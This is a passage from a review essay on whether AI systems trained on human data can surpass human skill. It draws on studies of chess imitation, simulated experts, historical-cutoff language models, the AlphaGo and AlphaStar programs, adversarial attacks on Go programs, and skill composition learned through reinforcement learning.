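The games fit the idea that the models improved mainly by avoiding blunders. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. It improved the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, and much of that gain came from a few positions where the improvement was much larger.

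Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. In positions common enough to measure, players under the 1500 cap varied their moves less than those under 1300, who varied less than those under 1000. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does the same. This explanation is plausible, but the three sets of games also differ in player strength, and nobody varied the diversity while holding strength fixed.

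Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise. This is clearly right for single moves, because many players already choose the winning move. It is less clear for whole games and proofs. If people get each of twenty steps right 60% of the time, only about one attempt in 27,000 gets all twenty right. A collection of human attempts might therefore contain no flawless solution, yet a model that always takes the most common step would produce one. That solution would be new, even though each step is the one people usually choose.

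### Denoising, selection and generalization

The chess experiment shows only one way for an imitator to outdo its sources. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. They tested each with simulated experts, which let them control exactly what each expert knew.

The researchers took the structure of a real database of facts and replaced its people, countries and other entities with invented names, so that no model could have already been trained on the facts. Each simulated expert wrote paragraphs from its own copy of this database, in which some facts were wrong. The researchers then trained a language model on the paragraphs and asked it to complete statements from the correct version of the database.

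Denoising is the vote just described. In this test, each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right when it always chose the most likely answer. For any one fact, about 20 experts gave the correct answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. At a temperature of 1, the model did about as well as a single expert. Abreu and colleagues could add experts without making any of them more skilled, so this test is better evidence for the role of diversity than the chess games.

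Selection depends on people writing mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 95% of the time in their own field and 20% of the time in the other's. On a test split equally between the two fields, each scores 57.5%. If 90% of the text on each subject comes from its specialist, a model that samples at a temperature of 1 scores 87.5%. The earlier arithmetic doesn't apply here because people are no longer equally likely to contribute to every question. Selection can also overcome a popular error if the people who believe it write about the subject less often than those who know better.

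In the simulation of selection, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular areas. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect with enough experts, and it rose as the experts kept more strictly to their own areas.

Generalization is the only one of the three in which no expert knows the answer. Suppose one expert knows that Anna's mother is Berta and another knows that Berta was born in Corvia. Neither can say where Anna's mother was born, but a model that has learned both facts might. To teach the model the form of such questions, Abreu and colleagues included in the training data up to 80,000 two-step facts whose halves were known to the same expert. They then tested the model on two-step facts whose halves were known to different experts.

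With all 80,000 examples, the model answered 34% of these questions correctly. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the entity that most often goes with the second relation, would have scored 20%. Varying the wording of the paragraphs raised the model's score to 37%. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact first, it scored over 60%. It recalled the single facts nearly perfectly throughout, so without the written step it usually failed to combine two facts it could recall separately. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing the intermediate fact turns the problem back into selection, because each step is then a fact that some expert knew.

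Denoising and selection thus produce cleaner or broader versions of human work. Each individual choice is one that some contributors would have made, even if nobody could have made all of them. Generalization can produce a result that no contributor knew, but in this experiment the method was still an ordinary one that the training examples demonstrated, looking up one fact and then another. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme leaves out what they call skill discovery. That category includes solutions that need a new method, and none of their experiments tests for one. A later section describes attempts to teach the combination of skills by reward.

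### Predicting more than the recorder understood

In all these experiments, the contributors' knowledge determined what they wrote. But people also record things they can't predict or explain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute base an argument on this in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book on the dangers of AI.

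Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI trained only on texts from before 1602 that has to predict each entry in the journal of the astronomer Tycho Brahe. Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night but never found the laws that govern its motion. The AI is scored on how well it predicts the positions he wrote down. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors, would therefore strengthen any part of the network that worked out when Mars appears to reverse direction in the sky. They conclude that training would strongly favor scientific insights that Brahe never had, and that human data alone is enough, in principle, to train an AI that surpasses people.

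The first half of this argument is sound, for the same reason that a model that predicts a tide table well is predicting tides. The step from accurate predictions to scientific insight is weaker, because a network could predict well without using the underlying law. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a note that models trained on orbits have so far failed to apply Newton's mechanics, though they consider this a limit of current models, not of the principle.

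Vafa, Chang and colleagues reported such a failure in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems outside the training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet. If the network had already been using Newton's law, it should have needed few examples to do this well.

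According to Newton's law, the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described the model's answers on each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force depended on only one of the masses and not on distance. The same search recovered the correct law every time from a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

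They found something similar with the board game Othello. A model that had learned to predict moves was trained further to reconstruct the board. It often put pieces on the wrong squares, but the legal moves on its mistaken board frequently matched those on the real one. The model had often recovered only as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit failure to that model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token. The tokens for neighbouring intervals start out unrelated, and even after long training the network had only a rough internal map of which positions were close together. A network can't easily compute a force that depends on distance without a good map of distances.

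Liu and colleagues gave the network the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise to its inputs during training so that it learned to recover from small errors. They then checked which physical quantities they could read off its internal activity with a linear formula. When the network received 100 past positions, they could read off the parameters of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it received only two, they could read off the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). The 100-position network resembles Kepler, who fitted ellipses to orbits, and the two-position network resembles Newton, who derived the motion from forces.

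This partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because Brahe didn't know about the ellipses either, and the network arrived at them from prediction alone. However, the ellipse-fitting network also predicted more accurately than the force-based one. If the only goal is to predict the planet's path, nothing in training favors replacing Kepler's method with Newton's, although Newton's also explains much besides planets. Liu and colleagues obtained the force-based network by restricting its input to two positions, because they already knew that Newton's equation needs no more.

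A network that had found the ellipses might not describe them in its answers. If someone asked the AI trained on texts up to 1601 why Mars turns back, training to imitate would favor the explanation an author of 1601 would have written, such as circles upon circles, even if the AI predicted the positions by some better method. The networks in these studies don't output any laws, and Liu and colleagues found the force and the ellipse only because they knew what to look for.

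The argument also depends on having plenty of observations. The orbit model learned from ten million solar systems, while Brahe had only one to observe. In the position paper *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that viewing creativity as data compression can't account for discoveries made with few observations, such as Einstein's general relativity. When observations are few, many theories fit them about equally well, so training a model to predict them does little to favour the right theory. Zahavy thinks that generative AI lacks a mechanism for proposing new explanatory hypotheses, but the scarcity of data doesn't support that strong a conclusion by itself.

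### Models with a historical cut-off

Researchers have begun to build models close to the one in the Brahe thought experiment by training them only on text from before some date. In principle, they can then test whether these models can reach discoveries that people made later. The cutoff date would also partly address Sutton's complaint that nobody knows what information a language model started with.

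*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that prompting modern models to write like people of an earlier period did not give convincing results, and that readers could still tell a fine-tuned model's output from authentic text. The alternative is to train a model from scratch on period text, as the researchers did with GPT-1914, a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914.

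More recent models are much larger. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text published between 1700 and 1913. There is also a classical Chinese model, *Lüshi-1840* (2026).

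So far, tests of these models have mostly checked whether the cut-off holds. Levine and colleagues gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured surprise, or how improbable the wording was according to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues also found higher surprise for later events in models with a cut-off, while a modern model's surprise changed little across periods. *Lüshi-1840* measured surprise year by year, using Chinese histories compiled after the model's cut-off. High surprise at later events means that the model has probably not read about them, but it doesn't show whether the model could have invented anything that came later.

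Levine and colleagues propose testing whether such a model can arrive at inventions and ideas from after its cut-off, such as Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, Turing's paper on computability of 1936 or Carlson's xerography patent of 1942. They also cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on data up to 1911 could discover general relativity on its own. They report no results for any of these, and neither Luo and colleagues nor the Lüshi-1840 researchers describe a test of this kind.

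Text from after the cutoff date can leak into the training data, which would make a success hard to interpret. Scanned books carry later library stamps, introductions and footnotes, and some documents have the wrong date. When someone asked an earlier version of talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-weight version reproduces some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. If such a model proposed something like a Turing machine, sceptics would reasonably ask whether Turing's paper had also got past the filter.

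A failure would be just as hard to interpret, because these models are weak. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie 35.6% on a set of harder school science questions, where guessing gives about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer weights than either, scored 51.6%. Some of this gap comes from questions about things nobody knew at the time, and some from poor transcription of old print. A model that struggles with school science is unlikely to find general relativity, whether or not imitation confines it to what the people it imitates knew.

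The closest thing to a positive result concerns programming. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples of Python, which first appeared in 1991, and asked them to write new functions. The models solved a few of the problems when given 100 attempts at each. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and talkie wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. But every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples, so the models were adapting methods they had just seen rather than inventing new ones. Their success rate was far below that of models trained on the web, though it rose slowly with more training computation.

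GPT-1900, a smaller model by Michael Hla, comes closer to a test of discovery, but it wasn't trained by imitation alone. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla used reinforcement learning to train it on observations that contradicted the physics of its time, including the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. The model has to reason about why the older theory fails. This version scored 0.58 on his physics evaluation, and the card mentions a later version that does better.

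The reward and the choice of observations both gave the model help that a physicist in 1899 didn't have, because someone who knows the later physics picked out the evidence that matters. According to a second model card, for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900. The version that scored 0.58 appears to derive from that model. Hla has also trained other models on a stricter collection that excludes such text. Asking one of them the same questions before and after the reinforcement learning would show how much of the answer it had already learned from imitation.

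## Game programs trained with and without human games

DeepMind trained most of its Go programs on human games before they learned from their own, but it trained AlphaGo Zero on no human games. These programs date from 2015 to 2017, and none is a language model. They still allow an unusually close comparison of training with and without human games, because the same laboratory built them all for Go and used the result of the game as the reward.

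### How a search uses move probabilities

The first published version of AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes its two main networks. The policy network gives every legal move a probability, and the value network estimates who will win from a position. The policy network learned to imitate human moves from 160,000 games on the Go server KGS, and its first choice matched the human move 57% of the time.

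AlphaGo combines the two networks in a tree search. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches the tree's edge. The program evaluates the position there and uses the result to update the average value of every move on the path. After many simulations, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most often.

At each step of a simulation, the program picks the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the move's average value so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The other is a bonus:

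bonus = c × P × √(all visits to this position) / (1 + visits to this move)

P is the policy network's probability for the move, and c is a constant, set to 5 in the version that played Fan Hui. The bonus directs the first simulations to the moves a human would probably play. A move's bonus shrinks as the search visits that move more often, while the bonus of an untried move keeps growing.

Suppose the policy network gives a favourite move 50%, and simulations put the favourite's value at 0.1, a 55% chance of winning. An untried move starts with a value of 0. If its probability is one in a hundred, its bonus overtakes the favourite's total after about 65 simulations. If its probability is one in 10,000, this takes about 50,000. The program then evaluates the move for the first time. If the move turns out to win 60% of the time, it attracts nearly all further simulations, but it needs another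 50,000 or so to become the most visited. (This leaves out the other moves, as well as a temperature of 0.67 that the Fan Hui version applied to the network's probabilities.)

A low starting probability therefore delays the search's consideration of a move but doesn't exclude the move, as expected under the distributional account. In a match, the program was fast enough to make this delay tolerable. Each processor thread could play out about 1,000 simulated games a second, and the larger version of the program ran on 1,202 processors. The match version also kept searching if the most visited move was not the one with the highest value, which gave it more time to settle on a good move it had found late.

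DeepMind had trained a second policy network, which started as a copy of the one trained to imitate human moves and then learned by reinforcement from games against earlier versions of itself. Without search, it won more than 80% of its games against the original. But Silver and colleagues found that it guided the search less well. They presume this is because people choose a diverse set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning optimises for the single best one. This resembles the loss of coverage described earlier.

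The program that beat Fan Hui thus took its candidate moves from a network that only imitated people, but its evaluation of positions could lead it away from human play. To train the value network, the developers generated 30 million games. In each, the imitating network played the opening, the program then made one legal move at random, and the reinforced network played both sides to the end. The value network learned from the position just after the random move, so its training included positions that a sensible player would never have reached.

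### Move 37

A later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Commentators took its move 37 in the second game for a mistake. The move placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. In a post after the match, Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. DeepMind's page about the program, *AlphaGo*, repeats the figure, and in a Google Arts & Culture exhibit, Fan Hui attributes it to AlphaGo's own calculations.

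The figure is therefore a network's estimate, and all three accounts of it trace to the company that built the program. Nobody has counted how often people play this move, and a count would be impossible because a position 36 moves into a game has usually never occurred before. The earlier network's 57% accuracy applies to its first choices, so it doesn't show that moves rated at one in 10,000 are really that rare.

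About 325 points on the board were empty, so a random choice would have landed on this move one time in 325. If the estimate is roughly right, imitating human games made this good move about 30 times less likely than that. Imitation also made a great many bad moves less likely, which is why a search guided by human games is still far more efficient than one that tries points at random.

However, a probability of 1 in 10,000 is less remarkable than it sounds. If all 325 points had probabilities that low, together they would account for about 3% of the moves played. Over the roughly one thousand moves of a five-game match, several such moves would be unsurprising, and most would be blunders. Google gives the same probability for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win. Move 37 stands out because the program found a good move among hundreds of unlikely ones.

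Move 37 meets one of the tests proposed at the start, because strong players would give it almost no chance of being played. The program that played it was first trained on human games, so the move counts against the strong claim as it applies to results. But it is only one move, and Lee played one just as improbable two games later, so people can find such moves too.

### Learning without human games

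*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which has one network that outputs both move probabilities and a value. The network started from random weights, and the program played against itself, running 1,600 simulations for each move.

After each game, the program adjusts the network's value for every position towards the actual result, and its move probabilities towards the share of visits that the search gave each move. If the network gave a move a probability of 0.01% and 60% of the search's visits then went to it, the target for that move becomes 60%. The improved network guides the next search, whose results become the next targets. This is close to imitation learning, except that the network imitates its own search, which usually picks much stronger moves than the network does alone.

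But a search of 1,600 simulations is too short to reach a move with a probability of one in 10,000. In the example above, with a constant of 5, the first visit came after about 50,000. A network that once gave a good move a tiny probability could therefore go on neglecting it. To prevent this, the program adds noise to the probabilities at the start of each search during self-play:

new P = 0.75 × (network's probability) + 0.25 × (random share)

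The random shares add up to one over all moves. The program draws them from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.03, which concentrates most of the total on a few randomly chosen moves. On a nearly empty board, a given move has about a one-in-fifty chance of receiving enough noise to lift its probability to at least 1%. With the constant of 5, it would then get its first visit within about 65 simulations. The search drops the move again if it is bad, but a good move collects visits, and the network learns to give it a higher probability without the noise. For the first 30 moves of each game, the program also samples moves in proportion to their visits instead of always playing the most visited one, so that its games cover more positions.

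Go is particularly well suited to learning without human games. Every game has a winner, even between two random players, so the first games contain some information about which positions are good. By contrast, a program that types random mathematical proofs could run for years without a reward. Although AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, people gave it the exact rules, which let its search simulate moves without error, and designed its network to fit the board's grid.

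### The same network with two kinds of training

To separate the effect of human games from that of the network's design, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in the KGS games. On professional games that neither network had trained on, the human-trained network's first choice matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. The human-trained network played better at first, but the self-taught network defeated it within 24 hours of training.

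The self-taught network was trained without human games, but its first choice matched the professional's move in 49% of positions. A larger version reached 51.3%, although it was by then far stronger than any professional. Some of this agreement is trivial, because many positions have an obvious move. The human-trained network matched 54.3%, but most of that agreement needn't come from imitation, since the self-taught network reached 49% without any human games.

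The test is limited as a comparison of methods because the self-taught player may have won partly by judging positions better, rather than by proposing better moves. The search relies on good evaluations, and the self-taught network predicted who won professional games with a squared error of 0.177, against 0.207 for the human-trained network. The paper's text says the human-trained network was better at this, which contradicts the paper's own figures. The developers had given this prediction a weight of only 0.01 when training on human games, to stop the network from memorising the results.

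More importantly for the strong claim, the human-trained network received no reinforcement learning. The test therefore compares imitation alone with self-play alone. It supports Silver and Sutton's doubts about imitation "in isolation", but does not show what the human-trained network could have learned through reinforcement learning.

Zero's development also suggests which human solutions a learner finds on its own. After three hours, it concentrated greedily on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its games showed the basic ideas of territory, influence and which groups of stones can survive. It rediscovered five joseki, which are standard corner sequences that professionals use. However, it did not learn the game in the same order as people. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things beginners learn, surprisingly late.

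After 47 hours of training, the program's most frequent corner sequence was one also common among professionals, an invasion at the point three lines from both edges. It later favoured a previously unknown variation of this sequence. Training without human data therefore led first towards human solutions and then away from them, so a comparison at 47 hours would have suggested that the two kinds of training converge.

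### AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 after three days of training. The programs differed in their networks as well as in their use of human games, so the result can't be credited to removing human games alone. To isolate the effect of the networks, Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a residual one, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, improved the rating by more than 600 points. Combining AlphaGo Lee's two networks into one added about 600 more. Together, these changes would account for most of the rating gap between the programs.

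AlphaGo Master is a much better comparison because it used the same network design, reinforcement-learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but its training started from human games. In January 2017 it won 60 online games against the strongest professionals and lost none.

| Program | Trained first on human games | Handcrafted features and rollouts | Network | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | yes | yes | separate, not residual | 3,739 |
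| AlphaGo Master | yes | yes | combined, residual | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | no | no | combined, residual | 5,185 |

The ratings come from a tournament with five seconds per move, in which Zero used a larger network that had trained for 40 days on 29 million games. On this scale, a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning, and Zero's 327-point lead over Master means about 87%. In a separate match with two hours per player, Zero won 89 of 100 games against Master, close to the rate expected from the ratings.

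The match doesn't show that human games made Master weaker. Master's network also received handcrafted features, such as the number of empty points next to each group of stones, while Zero's received only the stones. Master evaluated positions partly with rollouts, which are quick simulated games played to the end, while Zero used only the network's value. Either difference could have weakened Master. The description of Master doesn't give its training time or number of games, so Zero may have trained for longer. There was also only one run of each program, so it's unknown how much two runs from the same start would have differed.

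A clean test would start several training runs from human games and several from random weights, using the same network design, features and amount of computation for all of them. It would record the moves as well as the ratings. If the two groups converged, starting from human games would have changed only how fast the programs learned. If they stayed apart, it would matter whether the programs started from human games had ever tried the better moves, since noise should eventually lead them to do so.

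Even without that test, Master is a serious problem for the strong claim in its usual form. Its training began with imitation, and after reinforcement learning it won all 60 of its games against the best professionals. This is hard to describe as human play with the mistakes removed. Master's rating was 1,119 points higher than that of AlphaGo Lee, which had already beaten one of the world's best players. That gap implies that Master would have won more than 99% of games between the two. But strength is only indirect evidence about how unusual Master's moves were, because a player could in principle win every game by always choosing the best of the moves that some professional would consider.

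It is therefore unclear how much the human games weakened Master, or whether its network computed in a human way. These Go programs' methods also differ from those of most language models. Search still helped AlphaGo Zero a great deal after training, since its network had a rating of only 3,055 when it played its most probable move without looking ahead. A system that cannot easily simulate the consequences of an unusual step has less opportunity to discover that the step is good.

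### StarCraft and the cost of exploration

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight, in real time and without seeing the whole map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes AlphaStar, a program that reached a higher rating than 99.8% of ranked human players in 2019. AlphaStar chooses among about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and the game is won or lost only after thousands of steps.

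They explain the difficulty with an example. Suppose a program has learned to fight well with ground units. Air units might be better, but only after it has learned to build and use them skilfully. At first, trying them makes it play worse, so the reward discourages the attempts that could lead to a better strategy. The program is very unlikely to find the whole sequence by chance. This is harder than the earlier examples of many unusual steps, because here the intermediate steps lower the chance of winning.

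AlphaStar used recordings of human games in three ways. It first learned to imitate the players in them, which placed it above 84% of human players. During reinforcement learning, it received a penalty when its action probabilities moved away from those of the version trained only to imitate. In some games, it also received a reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which a player put up buildings.

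Vinyals and colleagues measured how much each use of human games contributed in a simplified version of the experiment, with one map and one pairing of the game's three races. On their rating scale, a program that never acts scores 0, and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores about 418.

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
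| The same, with a penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies as well | 1,540 |

Without human games, the program played worse than the very easy opponent. Training it by imitation and then by reward scored only 84 points higher than imitation alone. Adding a penalty for departing from human play raised the score by another 380 points. The penalty apparently kept the program from abandoning strategies before it had learned to carry them out.

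DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) concludes that a program would have had almost no chance of developing successful strategies without some prior knowledge. This conclusion is about how much training would be needed, since the simplified runs ended after ten billion steps and other ways of exploring might do better. It does suggest that human data can greatly reduce the training needed for strong play, even though it was unnecessary in Go.

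The evidence is less clear on whether AlphaStar moved beyond human play. Diego Schwimer, a professional player, described its strategies and style as entirely its own, and another, Grzegorz Komincz, said it had developed its own strategies differently from human players. But Dario Wünsch, a professional who worked on the project, said it did not feel superhuman, or at least not beyond what a person could theoretically achieve. DeepMind selected these remarks for an announcement, and none of them measures how rare AlphaStar's strategies were among people. The remarks are consistent with AlphaStar starting near human play and moving some distance from it despite the penalty for doing so.

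### Diplomacy and human conventions

In Go and StarCraft, one player's gain is the other's loss. A perfect strategy for such a game guarantees at least an even result on average against any opponent, however the opponent learned to play. That guarantee does not hold in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory but need one another's help to do well. All players write their orders at the same time, and one player's army can support another's attack.

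Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, used no human games to train DORA, a program that plays a form of Diplomacy in which players cannot exchange messages. DORA reached superhuman strength in a two-player variant. In the full seven-player game, it learned a way of playing that was incompatible with that of programs trained first on human games. Neither way is necessarily a mistake. Each may work well only when the other players share it, like driving on the left side of the road.

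The same group used human games in their next program, Diplodocus (*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, 2022). Diplodocus learns from reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from a model of human play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions each scored higher on average than every participant who played more than two games.

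This does not support the strong claim. When the other players are human, their conventions are part of the problem, and a good solution must account for them. A program can resemble people in this game because playing that way earns more reward. The same applies to a language model that has to write instructions people can follow, but not to one that has to find a proof for an automatic checker.

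DORA also shows that removing human data does not make a program neutral between strategies. It learned one set of conventions by playing against itself and had no experience of the others.

### Blind spots of self-taught Go programs

Go programs show the same dependence on past games, even though Go has no conventions for players to agree on. The Go program KataGo learned almost entirely from games against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general.

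The attacker led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to escape. The trick was simple enough for human experts to learn and use to beat superhuman programs without help from a computer. It also worked, without further training, against other strong Go programs.

A likely explanation is that such rings hardly ever occur in games between strong players, so KataGo had little training in judging them. Noise in self-play doesn't solve this, because it makes the program try neglected moves from positions it already reaches, whereas the ring takes a long series of strange moves by an opponent who is deliberately building it. If this explanation is right, KataGo's evaluation was unreliable in positions that rarely arose in its own games, much as a program trained on human games may neglect moves that people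 rarely play.

Rarity may not fully explain the weakness. Wang and colleagues found that it persisted even after KataGo's developers had trained the program on games with this kind of attack. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tried three defences, including more extensive training against attackers and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three, mostly with other versions of the ring.

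AlphaStar's developers had already dealt with a related problem. A program that plays only against itself can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, and lose the ability to beat those it has given up. Vinyals and colleagues therefore trained additional programs, called exploiters, to find weaknesses in the main ones. The exploiters exposed the main programs to situations that ordinary self-play would have missed. They too started from human games, and the developers periodically reset them to keep their strategies varied.

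## Experiments that control what a model starts from

Outsiders rarely know what text a large language model learned from, so several research groups have built artificial tasks. They teach a model certain skills, check that it fails at something harder, and then train it with reinforcement learning.

### Combining known skills

One way to go beyond existing solutions is to combine known techniques in new ways. A field with 1,000 known techniques has about 166 million possible sets of three (1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6). Researchers trying 10,000 new sets a year would need more than 16,000 years to try them all. Most sets would be useless, but a model that combined techniques reliably could reach new results even if people had invented every technique it used.

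Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reward can teach a model to combine skills. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for instance by reversing it or deleting adjacent duplicate letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They taught all 25 to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They gave the model a function's definition only while it generated worked examples, then trained it on the correct examples with the definitions removed, so it had to memorise what each name meant.

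In the second stage, the model had to predict the output of nested functions, such as func_2 applied to the output of func_16. The reward depended only on whether the final string was correct. Yuan and colleagues trained the model on combinations of some functions and tested it on combinations of the others, so no test pair had appeared during this stage.

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
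|---|---|---|
| Reward on single functions only | below 25% | near zero |
| Imitation of its own correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reward on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

Training by reward on pairs also raised accuracy on four-function problems from 1% to about 15%. The model trained on single functions solved about 90% of single-function problems, so it could apply the functions separately but could not combine them. In most of its failures on three-function problems, it either ignored the nesting or misread it. After training on pairs, the model never ignored the nesting, and its most common mistake was to get a single function wrong.

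The middle row of the table is hard to explain with the simplified scheme described earlier, in which reward just multiplies each method's probability by its success rate. Under that scheme, imitating only correct answers should have much the same effect as reinforcement learning, yet it barely helped. Reinforcement learning also makes failed attempts less likely, and here it updated the model after every small batch of fresh attempts. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

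The ability to combine skills carried over to another task. In the number game Countdown, a player uses arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target, for instance 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). Yuan and colleagues taught one copy of the model the basic skills of Countdown by imitation, then trained it by reward to combine string functions, using only string problems. It solved 35% of three-number Countdown problems, compared with 17% before the reward training and 20% after reward training on single string functions. A copy that had learned to combine string functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely.

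These results were new to the model, but the method was ordinary. The model worked out the inner function and then applied the outer one, and Llama had presumably read a great deal of code with nested functions. The ability was also already present, though rare, since the starting model solved about 5% of three-function problems. Still, the training did more than reduce the number of attempts needed. On five-function problems, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt per problem to about 25 points with 1,024.

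Larger models show a similar effect on less artificial problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems in pairs so that the second needed the answer to the first. Reward training on these pairs, rather than on the separate problems, raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

The shape of a combination matters as well as its length. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) drew each Countdown solution as a tree, with a branch for every intermediate result. After training by reward, models solved problems with more numbers than they had practised on, and used tree shapes they had not practised. They mastered shallow, balanced trees first. They continued to have more trouble with trees that grow to the right, as in 3 × (9 − (2 + 4)), than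 with other trees of the same depth.

An earlier study, *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), had much less encouraging results. *OMEGA* trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of mathematical skills, practised separately, and then tested it on problems that needed both. After training, the model was often right more than 69% of the time on the separate skills, but it usually gained only a few percentage points on the combined problems. For example, practice with greatest common divisors of integers and with roots of polynomials did not improve its ability to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

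Yuan and colleagues suggest that OMEGA's models failed to combine skills because they were not rewarded for it on any training problem, which matches the first row of the table. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, and that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

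But a reward for combining isn't always necessary. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Sun, Cao and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball. Each training problem had only one added feature, such as a moving container or gravity. After training, the model solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of these features, up from almost none before. The researchers suggest that two pieces of simulation code can be merged directly, whereas two mathematical strategies may need a new idea to connect them. This seems plausible, but they didn't test it.

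### Problems the starting model never solved

For another set of tasks, Sun, Cao and colleagues wanted puzzles that no language model could have encountered. They invented a programming language for Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. A program can remove a colour from the front of the tape and branch on that colour, or add a colour to the end. In the family of puzzles they studied most closely, the program must accept only tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

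Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 4 billion weights, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, so its average chance of success per attempt was below about one in 4,300, with 95% confidence. It learned nothing from a pass/fail reward, because attempts that all fail produce no update.

The researchers then rewarded partial success, measured by the share of test tapes a program handled correctly. This reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, while fewer than 1% of attempts were complete solutions. They then switched back to the pass/fail reward, and the success rate stayed below 1% for roughly another 450 steps, or some 350,000 attempts. After that it rose sharply, and the trained model ended close to 100% on the test puzzles. Researchers call this kind of sudden improvement after a long plateau grokking.

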